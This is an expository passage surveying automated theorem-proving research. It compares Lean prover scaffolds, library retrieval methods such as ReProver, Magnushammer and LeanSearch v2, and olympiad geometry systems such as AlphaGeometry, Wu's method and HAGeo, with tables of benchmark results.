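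MerLean solved one more problem than h1 in all three comparisons. On FormalQualBench without a time limit, the theorems MerLean solved cost an average of $118.35 each, and those h1 solved cost $43.92. These averages leave out failures, such as h1's on BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem from group theory. h1 failed to prove it in 11 attempts, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total. With the same model, MerLean proved it in just over three hours, using a decomposition with 32 nodes.

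BurnsidePrimeDegree is the clearest case in these experiments of a decomposition proving a theorem that a loop with the same model didn't. It's only one theorem, and 11 failures would not be very surprising if h1 had, say, a 20% chance of success per attempt. Moalla and colleagues found only one other such case among 707 problems, an open Erdős problem on which all of h1's runs ended in Lean timeouts. Their count favors h1, because it allows repeated attempts and sometimes a newer model.

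h1 did prove BurnsidePrimeDegree with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, though Moalla and colleagues accept that MerLean would probably improve with a newer model too.

All these experiments also come from people who built one of the systems being compared. Developers know how to tune their own system and have usually spent months fixing its failures, so the comparison may favor it. The weak DeepSeek baseline in the Goedel-Architect paper showed how much this can matter. *LEVER* reduces this risk by using the leading public agent as its baseline, but doesn't remove it.

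### Does a graph mainly keep prompts short?

LEVER beat a loop, and h1 tied with a graph. These results are compatible if performance depends on how much text the model has to reread. LEVER gives each lemma its own conversation and compresses any conversation that reaches 128,000 tokens. Goedel-Architect and h1 also keep their prompts fairly short. NearAI's agent, the one system of the four that clearly lost, is also the only one that lets a conversation grow to a million tokens.

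The cache table for LEVER gives a rough test of whether long conversations hurt NearAI mainly because rereading costs money. If so, cheaper rereading should shrink LEVER's lead. With 97% of the input from the cache, the lead falls from 13 problems to six, so the price of rereading explains about half of the difference in solves. The remaining six problems could arise because models get worse as their input grows, or because dividing the proof itself helps. They could also be partly luck, since at that price NearAI fails on only nine problems and LEVER on three.

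h1's results without reflection, the step that writes the summaries, point in the same direction. Without it, reaching Goedel-Architect's score of 508 cost $0.78 per problem, well above Goedel-Architect's $0.44. With it, h1 needed $0.46. A loop with poor memory was much more expensive than a blueprint, and a loop with good memory was not. The summaries also record what has failed, however, so this isn't a pure test of prompt length. The experiments on h1's turn limit are closer to one, and there the model solved fewer problems when its conversations could run to 200 turns than when they stopped at ten.

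BurnsidePrimeDegree doesn't fit this explanation as well, because h1's conversations were as short as usual and it still failed 11 times, while MerLean's decomposition worked. LEAP's results don't fit perfectly either, since letting branches share lemmas raised its score even though the version without sharing also worked on one lemma at a time. Shorter prompts can account for much of the saving on Putnam problems, but on harder theorems a good division into lemmas may add something that a summary can't.

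None of these papers reports a comparison of LEVER or LEAP with h1 using the same model and budget. *LEVER* uses NearAI's agent for its comparison. Moalla and colleagues stopped adding other systems to their comparisons on August 27, 2026, and included neither LEAP nor LEVER.

The published costs are not directly comparable either. LEVER's $0.95 is for 80 selected problems, while h1's $1.08 is for all 672. At the DeepSeek prices that Moalla and colleagues used, LEVER's work would have cost only a little over half as much. LEVER also used a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 0731, which is presumably newer than the one in Goedel-Architect's June experiments.

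A direct test could run h1 on LEVER's 80 problems with the same model version and $3 limit. Adding a version of LEVER that keeps its separate conversations but can't share lemmas or switch between plans would separate the effect of short prompts from the effect of the graph.

### Two models in two loops

Even a perfectly matched experiment wouldn't give the model and the scaffold fixed shares of the credit. Moalla and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 in both AxProverBase and h1, on the same 100 Putnam problems, with a limit of $20 per problem:

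| | Gemini 3 Flash | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase | 18 | x |
| h1 | 69 | 61 |

Opus did better than Flash in AxProverBase, and h1 did better than AxProverBase with both models, so x is between 19 and 60. The argument below holds for any value in that range. Higher values are more likely, because Requena and colleagues found that Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in AxProverBase.

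Which model does better therefore depends on the loop. One reason is invalid library imports, which h1 rules out. In AxProverBase, they caused 42.2% of Flash's failed compilations and 0.6% of Opus's. h1 solved a 1972 Putnam problem for 15 cents. On the same problem, AxProverBase with Flash tried to compile 287 proofs, 175 of which failed because of an import, and spent its full $20 without finding a solution.

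Another reason is that Opus costs ten times as much as Flash for input and about eight times as much for output, so $20 covers many more turns with Flash. The extra turns help little when the model keeps making the same mistake, but a great deal in a loop that lets it make steady progress.

Moving from Flash in AxProverBase to Opus in h1 raises the score from 18 to 61, a gain of 43 problems. If a team changes the loop first, the new loop adds 51 problems and the new model then lowers the score by eight. If the team changes the model first, the new model adds x − 18 problems, where x is Opus's score in AxProverBase, and the new loop adds 61 − x. Whether the model's share of the gain is negative or positive therefore depends only on the order of the changes.

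The interaction measures how far the two changes are from simply adding up. It is the total gain minus what each change would have achieved alone:

43 − 51 − (x − 18) = 10 − x

Since x is at least 19, the interaction is negative. The two changes overlap because a better loop fixes some problems that a better model would avoid.

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It takes the average contribution of each part over every possible order. With two parts, there are two orders:

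Model: ½ · [(x − 18) + (−8)] = (x − 26)/2

Loop: ½ · [51 + (61 − x)] = (112 − x)/2

The two shares always add up to 43. Here they are for three possible values of x:

| x | Interaction | Model's share | Loop's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | −3 | 46 |
| 40 | −30 | 7 | 36 |
| 60 | −50 | 17 | 26 |

The loop gets the larger share for every possible x. This conclusion is sound for these two models, two loops, problems and budget, but it doesn't extend much beyond them.

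Without a scaffold, the models that Requena and colleagues tested each solved about 5% of the same problems. Inside the AxProverBase scaffold, their results differed widely because the stronger models gained more from it.

h1 overtook AxProverBase only as spending increased, so the loop's contribution could be zero or negative with a small enough budget. The best model also changes with the budget. In h1, Leanstral 1.5, a small Mistral model trained to write Lean, was the cheapest way to solve up to 72 of the 100 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest for higher scores, up to 99.

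The Shapley value splits the interaction equally by convention, not because of anything the experiment measures. If a prover solves 60 problems with its model and checker together but none when either is missing, the Shapley value gives each part 30 problems. It would make the same equal split for any two parts that are useless without each other. The split doesn't show which part was harder to build or would be easier to replace. A more useful test for that is to replace one part with a specific alternative while keeping the other parts and the budget fixed.

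## How much comes from finding the right library theorem

Researchers can replace or remove a prover's library search without changing the model or the loop. Several groups have done this, and their results differ on how much the library search matters.

Mathlib contains more than a hundred thousand checked results. One recent search tool's index has 310,579 entries because it also includes definitions and facts that Lean generates automatically. Most proofs need only a few of these entries, but a prover that fails to find one it needs may have to prove its own version.

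*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) doesn't factor over the integers when p is prime. The classical proof makes a substitution and applies Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show a polynomial doesn't factor. The Lean proof can be much shorter, because Mathlib already has a theorem that cyclotomic polynomials don't factor, and two more facts show that this polynomial is cyclotomic. But the three facts are in different parts of the library, and the word "cyclotomic" doesn't appear in the problem.

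### Ways to pick facts

A short goal shows what makes premise selection hard. The Lean library defines the greatest common divisor by Euclid's method, so that gcd a b = gcd (b % a) a when a isn't zero, where % means the remainder. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, use the theorem gcd n n = n as an example. The case n = 0 is immediate. In the other case, n is m + 1 for some m, and unfolding the definition leaves this goal:

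gcd ((m + 1) % (m + 1)) (m + 1) = m + 1

The proof needs two library facts. First `mod_self` turns the remainder into 0, and then `gcd_zero_left` closes the goal.

A simple way to find them is by symbol overlap, which scores each fact by the share of its symbols that also occur in the goal. Here are the scores for the two useful facts and two useless ones, leaving out variables and the equals sign:

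| Fact | Statement | Symbols also in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| `gcd_comm` | gcd a b = gcd b a | 1 of 1 |
| `add_mod_right` | (a + b) % b = a % b | 2 of 2 |
| `mod_self` | a % a = 0 | 1 of 2 |
| `gcd_zero_left` | gcd 0 a = a | 1 of 2 |

The useless facts rank first because both useful ones contain a 0 and the goal doesn't. Once `mod_self` puts a 0 into the goal, `gcd_zero_left` gets a full score, but the prover has to find `mod_self` first. Giving rare symbols more weight helps in general, but a useful fact can still contain symbols that the goal lacks.

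Nearest-neighbour methods, like the one for choosing Rocq tactics, can also suggest facts that the proofs of similar goals used. If an earlier proof had to simplify a % a, it probably used `mod_self`. The fact doesn't have to resemble the goal, but these methods can't suggest a new fact until a proof has used it.

Neural networks entered the field around 2016. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024), early versions answered a yes-or-no question about each pair of theorem and fact. Many newer ones use embeddings. A network turns the goal into a list of numbers u and each fact into a list v, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

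similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Training moves goals closer to the facts that human proofs used and further from other facts. The system can compute the lists of numbers for every fact in the library in advance, so a search is fast. A second network, called a reranker, can then read the goal together with each of the best candidates, which is more accurate but too slow to do for the whole library.

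### ReProver and Magnushammer

ReProver, the prover in *LeanDojo*, used embeddings to retrieve 100 facts for each proof state, then put as many as would fit into the prompt of a small language model. It searched only facts that the current file could use, which cut the average number of candidates from 130,262 to 33,160.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 Mathlib theorems, chosen in two ways. A random choice makes the test easier than it looks, because Mathlib often has several similar theorems in a row, some with identical proofs, and the model may have trained on one of them. In the harder test, every proof uses at least one fact that no training proof used. These are the shares of theorems proved:

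| Method | Random choice | Proofs with an unseen fact |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a built-in tactic | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval added only about three percentage points in both tests, though that is a larger relative gain in the harder one. It didn't add more points there, even though the model can't have memorized when to use unseen facts, partly because the retriever also did worse. Its first ten results included 38.4% of the needed facts in the random test and 27.6% in the harder one. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, found 17.2% and 15.5%.

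*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in Isabelle. A typical Isabelle goal has 30,000 to 50,000 facts available. Magnushammer uses embeddings to select 1,024 of them, reranks those, and runs a fixed list of tactics with the best fact, the best two, the best four, and so on. It proved 59.5% of the PISA theorems in a single step, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer.

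Sledgehammer also sends goals to external provers, so that comparison doesn't isolate the choice of facts. A cleaner comparison keeps Magnushammer's symbolic tactics and budget and changes only the selector. The proof rate was 30.6% with BM25, 36.1% with OpenAI's general-purpose embeddings, and 59.5% with Magnushammer's trained selector, nearly twice the BM25 rate.

Even a version of the selector with only 920,000 parameters reached 40.7%. When Mikuła and colleagues replaced Sledgehammer in Thor with the full selector, Thor's score on PISA rose from 57.0% to 71.0%.

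The gain was probably smaller in ReProver because its language model had already learned many facts by name from the training proofs. Isabelle's tactics have not learned facts this way and depend on the selector for most of the facts they use.

### Searching from a plan

ReProver looks for facts that help with the next step of a proof, while Gao and colleagues' LeanSearch v2 can look for all the facts the whole proof will need.

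Its standard mode is an ordinary search engine. A language model has written a short description of every Mathlib entry, and the engine uses embeddings to find 50 candidates, then reranks them. On 810 test queries, the wanted entry was in the top ten results 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% without the reranker.

Its reasoning mode starts from a plan:

1. A language model sketches a proof in ordinary language and writes a search query for each step.
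2. Standard mode runs the queries.
3. A second model discards irrelevant results. It may keep nothing for a step, which is a sign that the library doesn't support it.
4. The first model judges whether the remaining facts support the whole plan. If not, it revises the plan and repeats the search, up to three times.

Gao and colleagues tested retrieval on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib, after experts had listed the facts each proof needs and which facts could replace one another. Their system's first ten results covered 46.1% of the needed facts on average, compared with 38.0% for the best general-purpose retrieval system. The best of three systems that search from the current proof state, including ReProver's retriever, covered 9.3%, partly because these systems are designed to help with one step at a time. Even in reasoning mode, the first ten results from Gao and colleagues' system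 contained everything needed for a complete proof for only 30.4% of the theorems.

Gao and colleagues tested whether better retrieval leads to more proofs by putting several search tools into the same simple loop, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight rounds of correction. They ran it on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems that is easier than FATE-X. The loop solved 4 problems without retrieval, 14 with standard mode and 20 with reasoning mode. Some of reasoning mode's six additional solutions may come from the plan itself, since this mode makes extra calls to a language model before the first attempt.

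### A graph of library facts

Mathlib's entries also form a graph, in which each finished definition or theorem links to the earlier ones it uses. This graph differs from the ones in LEAP and LEVER, whose nodes are goals. A prover can search the library graph from inside a simple loop, so good results from that search are not evidence that a graph of goals helps.

The links may not always help, even with retrieval. Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, trained a neural network to combine each entry's text with its links. Its first ten results included 50% of the needed facts, compared with 40% for ReProver's retriever. But the results improved slightly when they removed either the links between library entries or the links from proof states to entries. They suggest that the gain over ReProver may have come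 from changes in training rather than from the links.

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the links more directly. Its system takes 50 results from LeanSearch v2's standard search as starting points and ranks the entries around them with a version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. The ranking is based on a random walk that begins at one of the starting points, with better matches more likely to be chosen. At each step, the walk follows a random link to something the current entry uses, except that it returns to a starting point 15% of the time and whenever it reaches an entry with no links. The 200 entries it visits most become extra candidates, and a reranker compares the candidates with the query again.

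Suppose the walk has two starting points, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4. A uses X and Y, B uses only X, and neither X nor Y has links of its own. In the long run, the walk spends 32% of its time at A, 32% at X, 22% at B and 14% at Y. X was not among the original matches, but it ranks above B because both starting points use it.

One real query described "a family of morphisms between two functors" that satisfies a certain condition, which is the definition of a natural transformation. LeanSearch v2 found `NatTrans.mk`, the function that builds a natural transformation, but its first 100 results did not include `NatTrans` itself. Lean Graph Search used a link between the two to rank `NatTrans` third. Over the 810 queries, the share with the wanted entry among the first 100 results rose from 82.7% to 94.7%, but the ranking of the first ten hardly improved.

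Xu and colleagues then compared the search tools in one proving loop, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 32 attempted proofs per problem. The second column covers 50 of the recent Mathlib theorems, and the third covers the 60 problems of Lean-IMO-Bench:

| Search tool | FATE-H, of 100 | Mathlib, of 50 | Olympiad-style, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| LeanSearch v2, standard | 70 | 39 | 27 |
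| Lean Graph Search, standard | 71 | 41 | 31 |
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning | 73 | 41 | 31 |
| Lean Graph Search, reasoning | 75 | 39 | 29 |

The prover solved at least 42 more problems with any kind of retrieval than with none. The graph added much less. With it, the prover solved seven more problems in total than with LeanSearch v2 in standard mode, but two fewer than with LeanSearch v2 in reasoning mode. When Xu and colleagues repeated all the runs with a memory of failed attempts, the graph led standard mode by eight problems and reasoning mode by nine. The graph probably helps a little, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each configuration had only one run per problem.

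In the table, retrieval helped far more on algebra and Mathlib theorems than on olympiad problems, whose solutions depend less on advanced library results. With Lean Graph Search in standard mode, total spending on model calls fell by 22% on the Mathlib theorems, because the prover finished sooner. Spending rose by 9% on FATE-H and by 88% on the harder half of the olympiad problems, where the prover solved only two more problems.

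Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Mathematical Proof Generation Using Large Language Model Agents and Knowledge Graphs*, used a graph of mathematical concepts rather than one of Lean code. The graph in their system, KG-Prover, has 60,535 nodes and 305,452 links taken from ProofWiki, a website of definitions and proofs in ordinary language. A language model reads the pages closest to the problem and writes a proof in ordinary language, which DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 translates into Lean. If the proof fails, the system follows links to more pages and tries again, making at most three attempts.

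Averaged over six language models, KG-Prover solved 30.6% of miniF2F problems, against 26.2% for retrieval without links and 22.6% for no retrieval. These results also come from single runs. KG-Prover's average was 24.4% after the first attempt, so retries added 6.2 percentage points, and it is unclear how much the extra pages contributed to that gain. Li and colleagues also found that 35% of the problems failed because the Lean proof was wrong even though the ordinary-language proof was right. ProofWiki pages can do little to prevent such failures because they don't contain the names and exact forms of Mathlib's theorems.

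### What happens without the search tools

In AxProverBase's ablations, library search was the least useful of the parts tested, which seems to contradict these results. Yet Requena and colleagues also found that misnamed or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics were among the largest sources of error, and search should solve that problem.

Moalla and colleagues tested the same question in h1. They removed its library search, its scratch space for running fragments of Lean, and its language server, which looks up definitions and open goals. The model could still edit the proof and read the compiler's errors:

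| h1's tools | Putnam sample, of 100 | FATE-X, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 69 | 63 |
| No search, scratch space or language server | 49 | 49 |

Adding back any single search tool, or just the scratch space, recovered most of the loss. Removing any one tool from the full set reduced the number of problems solved by at most four. The tools therefore overlap heavily, so removing them one at a time would make each look almost worthless.

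The scratch space is the surprising case. It lets the model try a theorem name it half remembers and see whether the theorem exists and what it states, even though it isn't a search engine. In many cases, the model probably had a good idea of what the library contained and only needed an easy way to check.

Differences between the experiments help to explain why the findings conflict. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the loop without retrieval could look things up only by submitting a proof and reading the errors, so adding a search tool made a large difference. AxProverBase's test was less favourable to search because the model could search only once per proof and already had feedback and memory.

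The results still support Requena and colleagues' view that feedback matters more than search. On the Putnam sample, h1 solved 49 problems without any of these tools, while AxProverBase solved 18 with its search tools and the same Gemini 3 Flash model.

### Do stronger models remember the library?

Mathlib is public, and current models have almost certainly trained on much of it. If they remember it well enough, retrieval should matter less as models improve. The two FATE-H experiments give a rough test, because both used LeanSearch v2's reasoning mode in a similar loop:

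| Model and limit | No retrieval | LeanSearch v2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 rounds | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 rounds | 35 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 rounds | 47 | 73 |

Gemini solved more problems without retrieval than Sonnet did with it, so switching from Sonnet to Gemini helped more than giving Sonnet retrieval. But retrieval added 17 problems for Gemini in eight rounds, about as many as the 16 it added for Sonnet, and Gemini solved fewer problems in 32 rounds without retrieval than in eight rounds with it. The prompts for the two models differed somewhat, so the comparison between them is approximate. The newest models may lose less without retrieval.

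Recalling the library from training can also cause errors, because Mathlib changes quickly. Requena and colleagues found that Gemini models often used imports and names from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, even though the prompt gave the current versions and the models had search tools. *Ax-Prover* gives this as a reason for using live search, which always matches the installed version of the library.

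A capable model can sometimes complete a proof even when its first search misses the right theorem. Gao and colleagues note that strong agents reword their queries until a weak search engine finds something useful, or prove the missing lemma themselves. The resulting proof is valid but may be longer than necessary, and the new lemma may duplicate a result already in Mathlib, which its maintainers discourage.

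A model cannot have learned a lemma written after its training ended, or one in a private project. A prover has to look these lemmas up, and the Rocq experiments described earlier showed how much it can gain from recent proofs in the same project.

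## Olympiad geometry with and without a language model

The contribution of library search is hard to separate from the model's, because a model trained on Mathlib has already learned part of the library. The model's contribution is easier to isolate in plane geometry, where a symbolic engine can work alone until it needs a point or line that isn't in the figure. Researchers can then compare different ways of supplying one.

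Herbert Gelernter described his geometry machine, a program at IBM, in 1959. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from the theorem, but it also had a diagram, stored as coordinates for the points. If a subgoal required two segments to be equal but their lengths in the diagram differed, the program dropped that subgoal. Apart from rounding errors, this is safe because anything that follows from the hypotheses is true in every figure that satisfies them. When the program got stuck, it could add a line to the figure. Geometry provers since then have also needed a way to choose such additions, which mathematicians call auxiliary constructions.

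### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, a prover from Google DeepMind, gives deduction to a symbolic engine and constructions to a language model. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one" to everything it knows about the figure.
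2. An algebraic module works out further equalities between angles, ratios and distances.
3. The two take turns until neither can add a new fact, which usually takes seconds. If the theorem is among the facts, the proof is complete.
4. If it isn't, the language model proposes a new point, and the engine starts again with the larger figure.

Step 3 ends at a fixed point, a set of facts that already contains everything the rules can derive from it. A saturation prover also works toward a fixed point but often runs out of time or memory first. The geometry engine reaches one because it has a fixed set of points and only a few kinds of facts.

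The algebraic module turns geometry into linear equations. Let s(AB) be the angle that the line AB makes with the horizontal. If the angle between AB and BC equals the angle between XY and YZ, then

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

If the database has also found that AB is parallel to XY, then s(AB) = s(XY). Subtracting leaves s(BC) = s(YZ), so BC is parallel to YZ. The module finds all such consequences with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. It handles ratios the same way after taking logarithms, which turn division into subtraction.

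Trinh and colleagues' simplest example is the theorem that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine deduces everything it can without proving this, so the model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD are then congruent, because BD = DC, AB = AC and they share the side AD. The angle at B in one therefore equals the angle at C in the other, and because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

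A different engine might not need the midpoint. Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem by comparing the triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB. The usefulness of a construction therefore depends on the engine's rules, and a model has to learn what its engine can do.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model to propose auxiliary constructions without using any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the symbolic engine on them, and traced each resulting fact back to the points its proof used. If a proof used a point that the statement didn't need, that point became a training example of an auxiliary construction. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included constructions. The model has only 151 million parameters, and everything it learned about geometry came from the engine.

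### What the model added

The test set consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. It left out geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which AlphaGeometry's input language can't express. Trinh and colleagues report these results:

| System | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, in ordinary language | 0 |
| Full-angle method | 2 |
| Gröbner bases | 4 |
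| Deductive database | 7 |
| Deductive database with hand-written heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Full engine (database and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without extra training on constructions | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

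The full-angle method is an older rule-based approach, while Gröbner bases and Wu's method are algebraic.

The algebraic module doubled the engine's score, and the trained model added 11 problems. GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model, added only one in its place. Training the model on the engine's ordinary deductions, including proofs with no constructions, raised the score from 21 to 25, presumably because the model learned which steps the engine could deduce on its own.

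Search also contributed. AlphaGeometry normally kept the 512 most promising sets of constructions at each stage, for up to 16 stages. It solved 21 problems when it kept only eight sets, and the same number when it kept 512 but stopped after two stages. The model made less difference on 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the full engine with hand-written heuristics solved 92.2%.

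### Wu's method as a stronger baseline

Wu Wen-Tsün's method, published in 1978, assigns coordinates to the points and writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations. It then divides the conclusion by the hypotheses, one variable at a time. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate figures such as a triangle with all three corners on a line.

For example, suppose a circle has its centre at (0, 0) and a diameter from A = (−r, 0) to B = (r, 0). The theorem is that any other point C = (x, y) on the circle forms a right angle with A and B. The hypothesis is x² + y² − r² = 0. The lines AC and BC are perpendicular if

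(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0

Multiplying out gives x² + y² − r² = 0, which is the hypothesis, so the remainder is zero. The method needs no extra points and no search over proof steps, but for an olympiad problem the polynomials can become enormous.

Wu's method can in principle decide all 30 test problems. Trinh and colleagues allowed it 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported 15, although they couldn't express four of the problems in their software. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Both teams used the program Java Geometry Expert, so the difference may come from how they translated the problems for it.

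Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, with no language model and no added points, and stopped when either found a proof. This combination solved 21 problems, seven more than the engine alone, and reduced AlphaGeometry's lead over the best system without a language model from seven problems to four. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

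### Adding points without a neural network

The remaining lead disappeared in December 2025. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built a prover called HAGeo that has no neural network and runs on ordinary processors. These are their results on the same 30 problems:

| System | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
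| HAGeo's engine alone | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 |
| HAGeo's engine with random extra points | 25 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

AlphaGeometry's score here is 24 because Duan and colleagues found an error in its proof for Problem 1 of the 2020 olympiad. One step assumed, without proof, that three points were on a line. AlphaGeometry doesn't have a small kernel like Lean's to catch such a mistake. An olympiad gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

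HAGeo uses a diagram to find promising points, whereas Gelernter's program used one to reject bad subgoals. HAGeo computes candidate points from the diagram's coordinates and looks for those with a property that isn't obvious from their definition. For example, it may add the point where three or more lines meet, or a midpoint that lies on some other line or circle. If H is the point where a triangle's altitudes meet, reflecting H in the midpoint of a side gives a point on the circle through the three corners, so that point is a candidate. HAGeo made up to 4,096 attempts per problem, each time making six rounds of random choices from such candidates before rerunning the engine.

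The score of 25 for random points doesn't show that they are as good as AlphaGeometry's. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster, and it can also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's couldn't. The comparison between HAGeo and random points is cleaner, because both use the same engine and number of attempts. Duan and colleagues made it on a larger set of 409 olympiad-level problems, which users of a Chinese mathematics app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. With 2,048 attempts for HAGeo and for random points, the results were:

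| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Choosing points well clearly matters, and a prover can do much of it with a few rules. AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to keep 16 sets of constructions instead of 512 to run in the same time on one machine. But HAGeo also failed on most of the hardest problems, solving only nine of the 65 rated 5 or higher even with 8,192 attempts.

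The original AlphaGeometry paper included a baseline with heuristics, but it was weak. According to Duan and colleagues, the heuristics were fixed templates, such as adding one particular midpoint whenever the figure already contained two others. Comparing AlphaGeometry only with its own engine would credit the model with 11 problems. A faster engine with better rules and no model solved 14 more problems than AlphaGeometry's engine alone. The model found useful constructions, but on these problems it wasn't the only practical way to find them.

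### AlphaGeometry2 and later systems

AlphaGeometry's developers had meanwhile improved the engine and the model together. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports results on all the geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, split into 50 problems. The new engine alone solved 16, the first AlphaGeometry solved 27, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. The average gold medallist would score 40.9.

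Part of the gain comes from a larger formal language, which lets AlphaGeometry2 express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The new engine is also more than 300 times faster. On 25 problems that the engine can't solve alone, the average time to reach a fixed point fell from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The engine can also handle two names for the same point. To prove that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a circle, the model can propose X′, an intersection of a with the circle. If the engine proves that X′ lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle.

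The model is based on Gemini and trained on about 300 million theorems. Its input consists of the facts the engine has proved, the facts that would follow if the theorem were true, and other facts that hold in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove, much as LEAP's branches share lemmas.

The model's first suggestion is seldom enough to solve a problem. On 26 problems that need extra points added to the diagram, AlphaGeometry2's models solved two when they gave only their most likely answer, and nine with 32 samples but no tree search. The full system solved 26 more problems than its engine alone, so most of the gain from the model depended on searching over its suggestions.

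AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 of the original problems, and HAGeo solved 28. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 28 in a configuration that Chervonyi and colleagues describe as the first AlphaGeometry's setup. On their 409 problems, Duan and colleagues compare HAGeo only with the first AlphaGeometry, so it is unclear how much a strong model would add on the harder problems.

AlphaGeometry2's best-known construction also suggests that the gap may be small on some olympiad problems. In Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad, I is the centre of the inscribed circle of triangle ABC, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. AlphaGeometry2 solved the problem within 30 seconds by adding the point E where the perpendicular from A meets the line BI. Chervonyi and colleagues use the problem as an example of "superhuman creativity". But E also lies on KL, and Duan and colleagues illustrate one of their rules with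 the same point, in a triangle with its corners labelled differently. HAGeo also solved the problem, in under 20 seconds.

Other recent systems give the model more to do. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, in which a 32-billion-parameter model exchanges up to 200 messages with a symbolic engine in each attempt. The model can propose intermediate claims as well as points, and the engine's replies show which claims it could prove. With 256 attempts per problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50, against 43 for SeedGeometry, another specialised system. It solved two problems that AlphaGeometry2 had not, and it needed only about 13,000 training examples. Performance fell sharply when the model could add points but not propose claims. Most of the remaining problems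 require calculations that the engine can't express.

*Euclid-Omni* (August 2026) returns to the simpler division of labour. It reports solving 22 of the original 30 problems with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. That is an efficient use of data, but HAGeo solved six more problems with no model. General-purpose models were again poor substitutes for a trained one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, helped mostly on problems that needed at most one extra point.

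### Why other areas may be different

A simple method of proposing constructions works unusually well in geometry. HAGeo picks from a short list of basic constructions, the diagram shows which candidates have special properties, and the engine works out what follows in a couple of seconds. Algebra and combinatorics have no such list, and no engine that can quickly work out everything that follows from a new lemma.

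A complete procedure exists for this part of geometry, although it often runs out of memory. In contrast, Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide every statement about whole numbers.

Trinh and colleagues write that another field would need a formal language for its objects, a way to generate random premises, a strong symbolic engine, and a way to trace each result back to the premises it used before it could copy AlphaGeometry's training method. They expected combinatorics to be difficult because so little of it existed in formal languages.

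A prover without a specialised engine can do badly at geometry. LEAP, which has none, solved only two of the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems from Kung and colleagues, compared with 40 of the other 46. Geometry was by far its worst area, though it is where symbolic search does best when it has its own language and engine.

Gaps in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, probably explain part of this. When Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked so much olympiad geometry that many problems were impractical even to state, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The developers used AlphaGeometry2 for those problems instead. *MechGeo* (2026) is a more recent attempt to state and prove Euclidean geometry theorems in Lean.

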